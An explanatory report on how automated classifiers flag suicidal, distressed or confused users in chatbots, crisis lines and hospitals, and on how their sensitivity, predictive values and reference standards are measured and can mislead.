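# How well automated systems detect distressed or confused users in high-stakes settings, and whether they can replace human review

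## What these flags are and how their errors are counted

A distress flag is an automated signal that the person using a system may be suicidal, distressed or confused. The software that raises it is called a classifier, and it sorts messages or conversations into flagged and not flagged. Chatbot companies, telehealth providers, crisis lines, hospitals and carmakers use classifiers because they serve far more people than their staff can watch. Most classifiers that researchers have tested analyze text for suicidal ideation (thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan) or non-suicidal self-injury (deliberately hurting one's body without intending to die). A smaller group analyzes video or brain-wave recordings, mostly to detect confusion.

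### Where flags appear

The most familiar example is the crisis banner in a chatbot. Anthropic explains in *Protecting the well-being of our users* (2025) that a small AI model scans active conversations on Claude.ai. When it detects possible suicidal ideation, a banner points the user to a helpline, a trained person on chat or services in their country. The banner may also offer what Anthropic's help pages call a digital safety plan, a short personal plan for when thoughts of suicide or self-harm come up.

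Many telehealth providers and crisis lines answer messages in order of arrival, so a suicidal message can wait behind a request to move an appointment. *Using NLP to Detect Mental Health Crises* (2024), an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reports that the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline responded to 30% of chats and 56% of text messages in 2020. A classifier can move urgent messages to the front of the queue.

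Some flags go to other people. ChatGPT can alert parents when a linked teenage account shows signs of acute distress, and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar option for adults, who may name a friend or relative for the company to notify. In hospitals, software from Ceribell, a maker of bedside brain-wave monitors, notifies clinicians of patterns associated with delirium, an acute state of confusion common in seriously ill patients. Flags for teachers and drivers are newer. *ConfusionBench* (2026), a set of test videos of students, lists intelligent tutoring and learner monitoring among the uses for software that recognises confusion. All new cars and vans in the European Union must have a driver distraction warning as of 7 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026).

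### One message through the system

Suppose someone using a support chatbot types that she can't see the point of waking up tomorrow. Her message first goes through a filter that uses little compute and runs on everything users write. In older designs, this filter is a list of words and phrases. A short list would miss her message because it contains neither "suicide" nor "kill". Newer designs use an embedding model, which turns each text into a long series of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. This kind of filter can flag her message because it resembles known crisis messages, even if it shares no telling word with them.

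The system then gives the message a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to signal a crisis. Either the filter itself or a separate model produces this score. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes a telehealth system that uses a list of 275 terms followed by a regression model. The system flags a message only if its score passes a threshold that somebody has chosen. If her message scores 0.3, a threshold of 0.2 flags it and a threshold of 0.5 does not.

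Many systems then add a second check. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes one in Ash, a mental health chatbot from the company Slingshot AI. An embedding model first flags messages and is tuned to miss as little as possible. A slower language model then examines the flagged messages and discards those that look harmless. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter, built at the health company Verily, that uses its second stage differently. The first stage separates crisis from non-crisis, and the second names the type of crisis, such as suicide, psychosis or abuse.

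Systems respond to a flag in different ways. In Ash, a confirmed flag brings up a banner with crisis resources and puts the chatbot into a "risk mitigation mode", in which its replies are monitored more closely for up to five turns or until the session ends. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) mentions rerouting sensitive conversations to a safer model. Under Trusted Contact, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the person she named. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, aiming to do so in under one hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a brief notice that includes none of the chat.

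Ash's classifier runs separately from the model that holds the conversation and has no access to that model's replies. The chatbot may therefore detect a danger that the classifier missed and offer a crisis line. A banner can also appear above an ordinary reply, for instance when a user mentions suicidal thoughts from years ago.

### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

To count a classifier's errors, evaluators need a reference standard, which is the judgement or measurement they take as the right answer for each conversation. Medical researchers used to call this the "gold standard". Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, attributes the change of name to doubts about whether such standards deserved to be called "gold".

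Comparing the flag with the reference standard gives four possible outcomes. The numbers below come from an invented but plausible example in which 1% of 100,000 conversations involve a user at risk. The classifier flags 90% of those conversations and leaves 98% of the rest unflagged.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | *a*, true positives: 900 | *b*, false positives: 1,980 | 2,880 |
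| Not flagged | *c*, false negatives: 100 | *d*, true negatives: 97,020 | 97,120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Five measures follow from these cells.

| Measure | What it gives | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | share of at-risk cases that the classifier flags | *a* / (*a* + *c*) | 90% |
| False-negative rate | share of at-risk cases that it does not flag | *c* / (*a* + *c*), or 1 − sensitivity | 10% |
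| Specificity | share of cases not at risk that it leaves unflagged | *d* / (*b* + *d*) | 98% |
| Positive predictive value | share of flagged cases truly at risk | *a* / (*a* + *b*) | 31% |
| Negative predictive value | share of unflagged cases truly not at risk | *d* / (*c* + *d*) | 99.9% |

Computer scientists usually say "recall" for sensitivity and "precision" for positive predictive value. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are truly at risk, here 1%.

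Although the classifier's rates look good, more than two of every three flags are false alarms, because 2% of the 99,000 safe conversations (1,980) is more than 90% of the 1,000 at-risk ones (900). The last row of the table makes the classifier look better than it is. It correctly shows that 99.9% of the conversations left unflagged were safe, but the classifier still missed one at-risk user in ten. Software that never flagged anybody would score 99% on the same measure, because 99% of these conversations were safe to begin with. Overall accuracy, the share of all cases sorted correctly, is an even worse guide, because it is 97.9% for this classifier and 99% for software that flags nobody.

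Trevethan finds that people often confuse sensitivity with positive predictive value, and attributes the mistake to reversed logic. A dog is likely to have four legs, but that doesn't make a four-legged animal likely to be a dog. Similarly, if a system flags 90% of at-risk users, it doesn't follow that a flagged user has a 90% chance of being at risk. Sensitivity is calculated only from people who are at risk, and staff who receive a flag don't know whether the user is one of them.

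The number of errors also depends on whether evaluators count messages or users. If an at-risk user sends three alarming messages and the classifier flags one, counting by message gives two misses and counting by user gives none.

### Why rarity produces false alarms

Positive predictive value depends on prevalence in a way that a formula makes exact:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

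Here is the same classifier, with sensitivity still at 90% and specificity at 98%, applied to 100,000 cases from four different populations.

| Prevalence | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 98% | 90.7% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 83% | 98.9% |
| 1% | 900 | 100 | 1,980 | 31% | 99.9% |
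| 0.15% | 135 | 15 | 1,997 | 6% | 99.98% |

The top row resembles many published test sets, in which half the messages are crises. The bottom row is closer to a general-purpose chatbot, since OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Because such conversations are rare, OpenAI says it has to tolerate false positives to detect a useful share of them. Similarly, a very accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may still flag more healthy people than sick ones.

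Nelson and colleagues did this calculation for a real filter, which they tested on 900 simulated crisis messages and 900 harmless ones. The filter flagged 898 messages, of which only seven were false alarms, giving a positive predictive value of 99%. In a service where 2% of messages are crises, the projected value falls to 72%. The projection for a general moderation filter from OpenAI, tested on the same messages, was about 90%, even though it missed 523 of the 900 crises. The 90% is a loose estimate because it rests on a single false alarm, but the high number of misses is not in doubt. A reader who compared only the predictive values would have chosen the filter that missed more than half of the crisis messages.

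For rare events, specificity affects the share of flags that are correct far more than sensitivity does. In the 1% example, raising sensitivity to 100% would lift the positive predictive value from 31% to only 34%, while raising specificity from 98% to 99.8% would lift it to 82%. This is why designers add a second check. Suppose the first filter passes 950 of the 1,000 at-risk conversations and 9,900 of the others, and the second check confirms 900 of the 950 and discards 7,920 of the 9,900. Together they give the same results as the classifier in the example. Each stage misses 50 at-risk conversations, and the second cannot recover the first 50 because it never receives them.

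How stable sensitivity and specificity are across settings is less settled. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats them as generally stable for a given test, unlike the predictive values. Trevethan warns against regarding any of the four as a fixed attribute, since they depend on the strictness of the test and on the sample of people. His caution suits distress flags better. A classifier that easily distinguishes a suicidal message from a question about insurance may be less accurate when the other message is from someone who is grieving, and test sets can differ in how many insurance questions and grieving messages they contain.

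### Whether the flag is right, whether it helps and who checks it

All of these measures compare a flag with a reference standard, so they depend on what the flag is supposed to mean. Under Anthropic's protocol for suicide and self-harm risk, the banner also appears when a user asks how to help someone else in distress or discusses fiction that centres on suicide. The clinicians who labelled posts for *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025), a test set for crisis detection, marked only the writer's own experiences, not a friend's. A banner shown to someone worried about a friend is therefore correct by Anthropic's definition and a false alarm by that of *CRADLE Bench*. Neither definition is wrong, but a sensitivity figure is hard to interpret without knowing which one the evaluators used.

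A correct flag may also lead to no help, and a missed case may do no harm if another part of the system responds. An end-to-end failure occurs when an at-risk user receives no suitable help from any part of the system. Stamatis and colleagues count a failure when clinicians confirm suicidal or self-injury content in a session and neither the banner nor the chatbot offered crisis resources. This measure is closer to what matters to the user than the classifier's sensitivity alone, but it counts a session as a success if the helpline number appeared, whether or not the user called it.

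Systems differ in whether a person reviews a flag before the system acts on it. Ash shows its banner automatically, while Trusted Contact has trained people review each case before any notification goes out. Nelson and colleagues consider human oversight essential for their own filter, because even the best models produce many false alarms when crises are rare. Human review can raise the share of alerts that deserve action, but it can't raise sensitivity because reviewers see only what the software flags. In the worked example, they would receive 2,880 conversations, but none of the 100 that the software missed.

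Suicide risk in text has been studied most. *Digital Detection of Suicidal Ideation* (Trentarossi, Romão and colleagues, 2025) found 48 studies of detection in online posts alone. *Computational methods for the identification of suicidal ideation* (Gil Arias, Blandón Andrade and colleagues, 2026) analysed 25, after excluding the ten oldest that met its criteria. Most of the 25 used posts from Reddit and X, with samples from about 500 to more than 230,000, and they differed too much in their definitions and measures for the reviewers to pool the results. Studies of public posts are also only indirect evidence about private conversations with a chatbot. Other kinds of crisis have had less attention, which is why Byun and colleagues added domestic violence, rape, sexual harassment and child abuse to their test set.

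Studies of confusion have far fewer participants. Ceribell validated its delirium software on 225 adults in critical care. Mendu, Tesh and colleagues (2026), in *Video-based detection of Delirium in hospitalized adults*, studied 50 patients and call the result a proof of concept. *ConfusionBench* reports labelling problems in existing datasets of students, including clips labelled as not confused in which the student is visibly confused, and clips labelled as confused that show little sign of it.

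## Who decides whether a user was really in distress

Evaluators can check a classifier against several reference standards. If a woman types that she can't see the point of waking up tomorrow and the classifier flags her message, an evaluator could compare the flag with the words alone, a clinician's reading of the chat, a structured interview, her own answer to a direct question, or what happens to her over the next year. These standards may give different results, and each supports a different claim about the classifier.

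| Reference standard | How evaluators obtain it | What a match shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the message | Readers apply written rules to the text | The classifier finds a defined kind of statement | People at risk may not write about it |
| Clinician's reading | A clinician judges risk from the conversation | The classifier reproduces clinical judgement of a text | Clinicians disagree and can't ask the user anything |
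| Structured interview or scale | A trained person asks set questions and scores the answers | The classifier finds people whom a standard assessment would find | It takes time and depends on honest answers |
| User's own report | The user answers a question or questionnaire | The classifier finds people who say they are suicidal | Some people conceal it |
| Later event | Researchers follow users or search records for suicide attempts | The classifier predicts harm | Attempts are rare, and help after a flag may prevent them |

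### From the words on the screen to a later attempt

Written rules still leave room for judgement. *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that the health company Sword Health built for mental health chatbots. Its rules treat symptoms of depression without suicidal thoughts as safe, and "extreme hopelessness with forward-looking intent" as a self-harm risk. The message about waking up tomorrow could fit either category.

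The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale is more specific, running from a wish to be dead, through thoughts of a method and intent to act, to preparations and actual attempts. A wish not to wake up is at the mild end. In an interview, a clinician would ask the woman whether that was what she meant and whether she had thought about how she might die.

Researchers often apply such scales without the interview. Thomas, Lucht and colleagues (2025), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction*, used 1,348 chat sessions from krisenchat, a German crisis service for young people. Three raters, who had practised together on 50 other conversations, scored the transcripts on the Columbia scale and then settled their differences by discussion. The scores gave three categories: not suicidal, suicidal ideation, and "advanced suicidal engagement", which covers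 thoughts of a specific method, intent, preparations and attempts. In *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, four experts similarly scored 100 transcripts from a youth crisis line on a suicide-risk scale designed for nurses.

The researchers trained the German classifier on 1,011 sessions and tested it on the other 337. It put 79% of the test sessions in the right category. Its average area under the curve (AUC) was 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen case of the kind it is looking for a higher score than a randomly chosen other case. The AUC was highest for sessions without suicidal content (0.96) and lower for ideation (0.85) and advanced engagement (0.87).

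These results suggest that software can approximate what trained raters conclude from a transcript. They don't show that it matches a Columbia interview, because the raters could score only what the counsellor had asked and the young person had chosen to write. If nobody asked about a method, the transcript may not reveal whether the young person had one in mind. The comparison group was also unusually clean, because the researchers drew 500 sessions that counsellors had not marked as suicidal and replaced any in which they found suicidal thoughts or severe self-harm. Counsellors may have missed something in the replaced sessions, and a classifier would be especially useful in such cases.

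Evaluators can ask every user about distress, so self-reports can identify people who don't volunteer it. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, a study of a mental health chatbot, reports positive suicide-risk screens for 81 of 624 adults in a general group and 133 of 650 in a group with clinical symptoms. Some of these people may never have mentioned suicide in a chat. However, a "no" is weaker evidence than a "yes". *Artificial Intelligence for Management of Major Depression* warns that patients may not answer direct questions about suicide truthfully, and according to MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026), most people who die by suicide deny suicidal intent when asked. A classifier that perfectly matched users' answers would therefore miss many of the people who die by suicide.

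A clinician's judgment that a user is at risk can likewise differ from whether that user later attempts suicide. In an invented example, clinicians read the chats of 100,000 users and judge 1,000 to be at risk, and a classifier flags exactly those 1,000. Judged by the clinicians' labels, the classifier has a sensitivity and a positive predictive value of 100%. Over the next year, 20 of the flagged users attempt suicide, as do 50 of the 99,000 others. Judged by these attempts, the same flags have a sensitivity of 29% and a positive predictive value of 2%. The flags are still informative, since flagged users are about 40 times as likely to attempt suicide as unflagged ones, but calculating the 29% requires data on later attempts, which the clinicians' labels don't provide.

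Psychologists call these two claims "concurrent validity" and "prospective validity". Low, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *Text Psychometrics*, define the first as a match with an accepted measure taken at the same time, and the second as an association with later scores or behaviour. They tested prospective validity on conversations from Crisis Text Line, a US text service. Their model used the early part of a conversation to predict whether it would end in a request for emergency services, as 206 of the 2,358 test conversations did. It did about as well with three-quarters of the messages as with all of them. The model was predicting a decision that crisis staff made later in the same conversation, and it is unknown whether the texter would have come to harm without that request.

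Even a record of later suicide attempts is an imperfect standard once a system is in use. If a flag leads to help that prevents an attempt, the evaluator counts the correct flag as a false alarm. Researchers can reduce this problem by running the classifier for a time without acting on its flags, but at-risk users meanwhile get no benefit from it.

### How much readers agree

Most studies of distress in text rely on readers, so their results depend on whether different readers would choose the same labels. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items that readers label alike. It is misleading when nearly everything is safe, because two people who marked a few messages at random would still agree on most of the rest. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

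κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reader uses each label. Kappa is 1 when two readers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

Suppose two clinicians each mark 40 of 1,000 messages as at risk, but only 20 of the messages are the same. They agree on those 20 and on the 940 that both consider safe, so their observed agreement (*p*ₒ) is 0.96. By chance, both would mark a message as at risk with probability 0.04 × 0.04 and as safe with probability 0.96 × 0.96, so the agreement expected by chance (*p*ₑ) is about 0.923. Kappa is then (0.96 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or about 0.48. If each had marked 500 messages as at risk and they had still disagreed about 40, observed agreement would again be 0.96, but kappa would be 0.92.

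The low value reflects a problem with using one clinician's labels as the reference standard for testing software. The other clinician, tested the same way, would have a specificity of 98% but a sensitivity of only 50%, so software that matched a skilled clinician would look poor.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of readers. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Farinhas and colleagues report it for the test set that accompanies MindGuard. Ten psychologists played patients in chats with a language model, and three others labelled 1,134 of the "patients'" messages. They could see the earlier conversation but not the model's reply to the message they were rating. All three agreed on 94.4% of messages, but alpha was only 0.57. Farinhas and colleagues attribute the low alpha to how few messages were unsafe (96.3%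 were safe).

The arithmetic supports that explanation. When one of three psychologists dissents, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so with dissent on 5.6% of messages, pairs disagreed about 3.7% of the time. Because the psychologists seldom used the unsafe labels, pairs would have disagreed only about 8.7% of the time by chance. Agreement corrected for chance is therefore 1 − 3.7/8.7, or 0.57.

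In *aipsy-judge* (2026), which describes software for grading mental health chatbots, three language models checked 3,000 items for signs of a crisis. They were unanimous slightly less often than the psychologists, but their alpha was much higher because they marked more items as crises.

| | Three psychologists, MindGuard | Three language models, *aipsy-judge* |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,134 | 3,000 |
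| Unanimous | 94.4% | 93.2% |
| Share marked as unsafe or a crisis | 3.7% by majority vote | 10.7% to 16.2%, depending on the model |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.57 | 0.80 |

The last row does not show that the models read more carefully than the psychologists. The models' agreement with each other does not make them right either, since language models may share the same blind spots. Raw agreement figures, such as the 71–77% that OpenAI reports among its clinicians, are also hard to interpret without knowing how common each label was.

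The rarity of unsafe messages explains MindGuard's alpha, but the disagreement still matters. The psychologists disagreed on about 64 messages, while the majority considered only about 42 unsafe. If every disagreement was between safe and unsafe, the published figures imply that nearly 20 of the 42 were labeled unsafe by a vote of two to one, and that one psychologist saw a risk in about 45 messages that the test set counts as safe. If a classifier flags one of those 45, the test counts it as a false alarm, even though a licensed psychologist also saw a risk. Because there are so few unsafe messages, each one that the classifier catches or misses changes its sensitivity by more than two percentage points.

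Some researchers also use kappa to choose a model to do the labelling. In *Between Help and Harm* (2025), four experts and three language models labelled 206 messages by type of crisis, and the researchers selected gpt-4o-mini because it agreed best with the experts. That model may still agree poorly with them on a particular kind of crisis, and there were few examples of each kind because the 206 messages were split among six kinds of crisis and a "no crisis" label.

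### Whether expert disagreement excuses a model's errors

Some of a classifier's apparent errors may reflect disagreement among experts rather than a flaw in the classifier. Researchers in Switzerland tested this idea on 200 segments of real conversation from a mental health chatbot. Five clinical experts independently labelled each segment for suicide and crisis risk, and the researchers compared their consensus with the output of one language model under five prompts. The model's errors were concentrated in segments on which the experts had disagreed. The researchers concluded that most of the errors reflected irreducible uncertainty rather than a failure of the model.

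The clustering is informative, but it doesn't fully support the conclusion. When experts split three to two, the consensus label could easily have gone the other way, so even an excellent model will often appear to be wrong. A poor model would show a similar pattern, though, because messages that are hard for clinicians are usually hard for software too. The error rate on segments where all five experts agreed is more useful, because expert disagreement can't explain why a model missed a crisis that every expert saw.

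The same model went from missing 87% of at-risk segments to missing none as the prompts became more sensitive, so the misses were avoidable. But false alarms increased, and this trade-off between the two kinds of error may be impossible to eliminate when the only evidence is the text of a short segment. In practice, clinicians can reduce the uncertainty by asking the user what she meant, reading more of the conversation or checking her history.

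Experts can also disagree with each other. Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* (2026) reports that three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented mental health prompts and often disagreed, especially about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, the researchers traced the differences to the psychiatrists' training and clinical frameworks. Some put safety first, while others gave more weight to keeping the person engaged or to cultural context. Adding raters would not remove such differences, and their average score may not reflect any rater's view.

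The psychiatrists were rating replies, and experts may agree more easily on whether a user is in danger than on how to respond. The language models in *aipsy-judge* showed that pattern, agreeing well on whether a crisis was present and less well on how the chatbot had handled it. Still, the Stanford result suggests that not all disagreement reflects uncertainty about the user. Some comes from missing information, which a follow-up question might supply, and some from vague rules, which better definitions and joint training might fix. Where experts hold different views about what matters, an evaluator has to choose a standard and state it. Reporting sensitivity separately for unanimous and split cases would at least show readers how much of the error depends on that choice.

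### What reviewers found when they re-read the errors

Labels from crisis workers can also be wrong, because a busy worker may make a mistake or forget to record a risk. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* (Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues, 2023) examined this problem using 5,992 conversations from SafeUT, a crisis text service in the western United States. SafeUT's counsellors, who are licensed or license-eligible social workers, had rated 14.7% of the conversations as moderate risk or above. Measured against those ratings, the better of two classifiers had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 93%.

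Four reviewers then read the 65 test conversations on which the classifier and the counsellor disagreed. They looked for any discussion of suicide and judged the risk themselves.

| | "False negatives" (32) | "False positives" (33) |
|---|---|---|
| Counsellor's rating | Higher risk | Lower risk |
| Classifier's rating | Lower risk | Higher risk |
| Some sign or discussion of suicidality | 24 (75%) | 20 (60.6%) |
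| Reviewers judged higher risk | 17 (53.1%) | 13 (39.4%) |
| Client's concern fully resolved by the end | 20 (62.5%) | 14 (42.4%) |

Whether many of these results count as errors depends on what a flag is supposed to mean. If it means that suicide came up in the conversation, 20 of the 33 "false positives" were correct. If it means that the client was at higher risk, only 13 were correct according to the reviewers' table, though the article's text gives the reverse, with 40% judged lower risk. Suicide came up in 24 of the 32 "false negatives", so a classifier meant to catch any mention of it missed those. But in 20 of the 32, the client's concern had been resolved by the end, and the reviewers agreed with the classifier's lower rating in 15.

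Broadbent and colleagues suggest that the classifier learned real signs of risk despite inconsistent labels. That is plausible, but their review can't establish it, because the reviewers re-read only the disagreements, so every label they changed turned an error into a success. The test set held about 600 conversations, of which counsellors had rated about 88 as higher risk. Replacing the 65 disputed labels with the reviewers' judgements raises sensitivity from about 64% for the version they examined to about 80%. But nobody re-read the roughly 480 conversations that both the counsellor and the classifier had rated as lower risk. If reviewers had found a higher risk in 3% of those, sensitivity would fall to about 69%.

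A fairer check samples from every category. *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning* describes such a check on chats from the Israeli service Sahar. Volunteers label each chat as it happens, and three clinical psychologists independently reviewed 600 of them: 200 labelled non-suicidal, 200 with a general suicide risk and 200 with an imminent one. Because the sample includes chats in which the volunteer saw no suicide risk, the review can find cases that re-reading only the errors would miss.

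### Whether the test covers the ways people express distress

Even with accurate labels, a test can miss a classifier's failures if the test messages cover only some of the ways people express distress. Psychologists call adequate coverage "content validity". A depression questionnaire with questions about sadness but none about sleep or loss of interest would lack it. Similarly, a classifier can miss some expressions of distress and still score well, because phrases that are rare in the test set have little effect on the score.

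Low and colleagues trained or prompted several kinds of software to recognise 13 issues in Crisis Text Line conversations, including suicide, bullying and eating problems. They also tested the software on words and phrases that clinicians had all judged highly typical of an issue, such as "anorexia" for eating disorders. A competent classifier should recognise nearly all of these. Four of the methods had the same average AUC of 0.82 against the counsellors' labels, but they recognised very different shares of the typical phrases.

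| Method | AUC against counsellors' labels | Typical phrases recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity in meaning to one typical phrase | 0.82 | 51% |
| General-purpose word list, trained on 4,000 conversations | 0.82 | 77% |
| Gemma 7B, a small open language model | 0.82 | 91% |
| Similarity in meaning to many typical phrases | 0.82 | 100% |

The AUC alone gives no reason to prefer one of these methods to another. But the method in the first row missed about half of the most obvious expressions on average, and 84% of them for the issue it handled worst. In a separate test with Reddit posts, two larger models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, recognised 94% and 91% of the phrases. Both models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current models perform.

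The phrase test also has limits. The perfect score in the last row is unsurprising, because that method used typical phrases from the same clinician-checked list. The test measures only sensitivity, so software that flagged every phrase would score 100%. It also consists of obvious expressions, and the woman who can't see the point of waking up used none. Although a low score is a clear warning, a high score doesn't show that a classifier can recognise indirect language.

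Coverage also depends on which kinds of distress the designers try to detect. Bolpagni, Fietta and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying critical areas for safer mental health chatbot interactions*, asked 52 experts what a chatbot should monitor. The panel settled on 14 areas and separated suicidal thoughts from suicidal intent and attempts, since they call for different responses. It dropped hallucinations, delusions and mania, despite their severity, because the experts doubted that a chatbot could recognise them from text. A classifier built to this list could match every label in its test set and still miss a user with psychosis. Nearly all the panellists worked in Italy and most were clinical psychologists, so a different panel might have chosen different areas.

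## Why good results on test messages may not hold for real users

Even a test set that covers every kind of distress can give a misleading score if it contains too many easy cases. Almost any classifier will flag "I want to kill myself", but many will miss the woman who can't see the point of waking up tomorrow. Measured sensitivity is an average over all the at-risk messages in a test, so it depends on how many of them are explicit:

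sensitivity = (explicit share × sensitivity on explicit messages) + (indirect share × sensitivity on indirect messages)

Suppose a classifier flags 99% of explicit at-risk messages and 60% of indirect ones. Its sensitivity is 95% in a test where 90% of the at-risk messages are explicit, but 72% if only 30% are.

The choice of harmless messages affects specificity in the same way. Suppose the classifier leaves 99.5% of questions about appointments unflagged, but only 85% of messages from people who are grieving or recalling a past crisis. Its specificity is 99.5% on a test that contains only appointment questions and about 92% on an even mix of the two. Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. The share of flags that are correct also depends on prevalence.

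### The Verily filter on two sets of messages

Nelson and colleagues tested the Verily filter on two sets of messages with different mixes of cases. Language models wrote the first set, the 900 crisis and 900 harmless messages mentioned earlier. The crisis messages were split evenly among nine categories: abuse, neglect, eating-disorder behaviour, psychosis, self-harm, suicide, substance misuse, violence towards others, and mixtures of these. More than half of the 1,800 messages contained errors such as misspellings, and nearly half used texting shorthand such as "u" and "bc", so they resembled real texts in style.

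The content of the test messages probably made them easier to classify than real users' messages. About 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger directly. The other 9% were ambiguous, such as one from a person who felt she was "always walking on eggshells" around a man. About 9% of the crisis messages, including some of the direct ones, used slang or disguised words such as "unalive". The 900 non-crisis messages dealt with appointments, insurance, test results, diet and similar matters, so the filter mostly had to tell plain statements of danger from routine questions. The two clinicians who labelled the 1,800 messages disagreed on only about nine of them (kappa = 0.99).

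On this set, the Verily filter had a sensitivity of 0.990, with nine missed crises, and a specificity of 0.992. A filter that missed all of the roughly 80 ambiguous messages would still have had a sensitivity of 0.91. Because the Verily filter missed only nine crises in total, it must have caught at least 71 of the ambiguous ones. But 80 invented messages are a small sample of the ways people hint at danger.

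The second set consisted of 794 messages related to mental health from an NVIDIA dataset for training and testing content filters. Half were crises, and the focus was on suicide and self-harm. Two clinicians reviewed the existing labels and changed 55 of them. The filter's sensitivity was almost unchanged at 0.982, but its specificity fell to 0.859. It flagged about 56 of the 397 non-crisis messages, or 14%, compared with less than 1% in the first set. In a service where 2% of messages are crises, that difference would lower the positive predictive value from 72% to about 12%.

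Harmless messages in a collection about suicide and self-harm are probably worded more like real crisis messages than insurance questions are, which would explain the extra false alarms. But the two sets also differ in length and vocabulary, so the comparison can't show which difference caused them.

Nelson and colleagues ran two general-purpose filters on the same messages.

| Tool | Sensitivity, first set | Specificity, first set | Sensitivity, second set | Specificity, second set |
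|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily filter | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.859 |
| OpenAI moderation tool | 0.419 | 0.999 | 0.882 | 0.899 |
| NVIDIA guardrail | 0.759 | 0.756 | 0.907 | 0.886 |

The sensitivity of OpenAI's tool more than doubled from the first test set to the second. The tool doesn't cover all nine crisis categories in the first set, and its sensitivity for individual categories ranged from about 10% to 92%. A tool that caught 88% of messages about suicide and self-harm but 29% of those in the other seven categories would catch about 42% of the messages in the first set and 88% in a set limited to suicide and self-harm.

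A tool's measured sensitivity depends on the test, so neither 0.419 nor 0.882 is the true sensitivity of OpenAI's tool. The 0.882 figure is more useful to a company that wants to detect suicide risk, and 0.419 to one that also wants to detect abuse or psychosis.

Even the ranking of the tools depends on the test. The Verily filter's specificity was much higher than that of NVIDIA's guardrail on the first set and slightly lower on the second, though the second difference could be due to chance. NVIDIA's guardrail had an unfair advantage on the second set because its developers had trained it on some of those messages. Eight of the study's nine authors work for Verily and own shares in it, so a test by outsiders would be more convincing, although the filter's weakest result also comes from this study.

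### Coded language and ambiguous distress

Developers who lack real messages often use a language model to write examples, then train a classifier on most of them and test it on the rest. The test examples are new to the classifier, but the same language model wrote them and may have used similar phrasing in both sets. The classifier may therefore score well partly because it has learned that phrasing.

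ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail* gives results for both generated and handwritten examples. Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, built this free classifier with ROOST, an organisation that publishes open-source safety tools. Unlike the Verily filter, it checks the chatbot's replies for encouragement of suicide or instructions, so its results are not evidence about detecting distress in users. On 1,200 synthetic examples kept out of training, its F1 score was 0.99. F1 combines sensitivity (recall) and positive predictive value (precision) in one number:

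F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The classifier's F1 of 0.99 means its recall was at least 0.98, so it missed at most 2% of the harmful replies. On a smaller handcrafted set of indirect and coded cases, its recall was about 0.89, so it missed about 11%. ROOST says the remaining work includes checking the classifier on real chatbot output and supporting longer conversations.

JUN, a health chatbot for women of childbearing age on probation or other community supervision, had a similar weakness with users' messages. *Training an AI Chatbot to Manage Health in Underserved Populations* (Ihle, Wicks and colleagues, 2026) reports that six people wrote more than 5,000 example sentences for it, drawing on interviews with such women and using slang, misspellings and incomplete sentences. In a test on 178 messages, JUN was right 98% of the time when it classed a message as a crisis,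 but it caught only 83% of the 104 crisis messages, missing about 18. Ihle and colleagues suspect that it missed ambiguous signs of distress, since it caught overt threats. The 83% is lower than Verily's figure, but the two tests used different messages, so the figures don't show which classifier is better.

### The ChatGPT Health crisis banner

Researchers can also take a message and change a detail that shouldn't matter. This test avoids much of the disagreement about reference standards, because a reliable system should respond the same way to both versions, whatever the right response is.

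*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports such a test of OpenAI's consumer health tool. The researchers used its website between 9 and 11 January 2026, two to four days after it launched. Most of the study concerned how urgently the tool told people to seek care. A separate part recorded whether a "Help is available" banner linking to the US 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline appeared when a patient described suicidal thoughts.

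In one invented case, a 27-year-old who has had suicidal thoughts for weeks reports thoughts of taking a lot of pills. The researchers wrote 16 variants that differed in the patient's race and sex, whether the patient mentioned a comment such as a friend's reassurance, and whether the patient faced a barrier such as lack of insurance. The banner appeared in all 16 replies. When the researchers added normal lab results, it appeared in none of the 16, although normal lab results do not make a suicidal patient safer.

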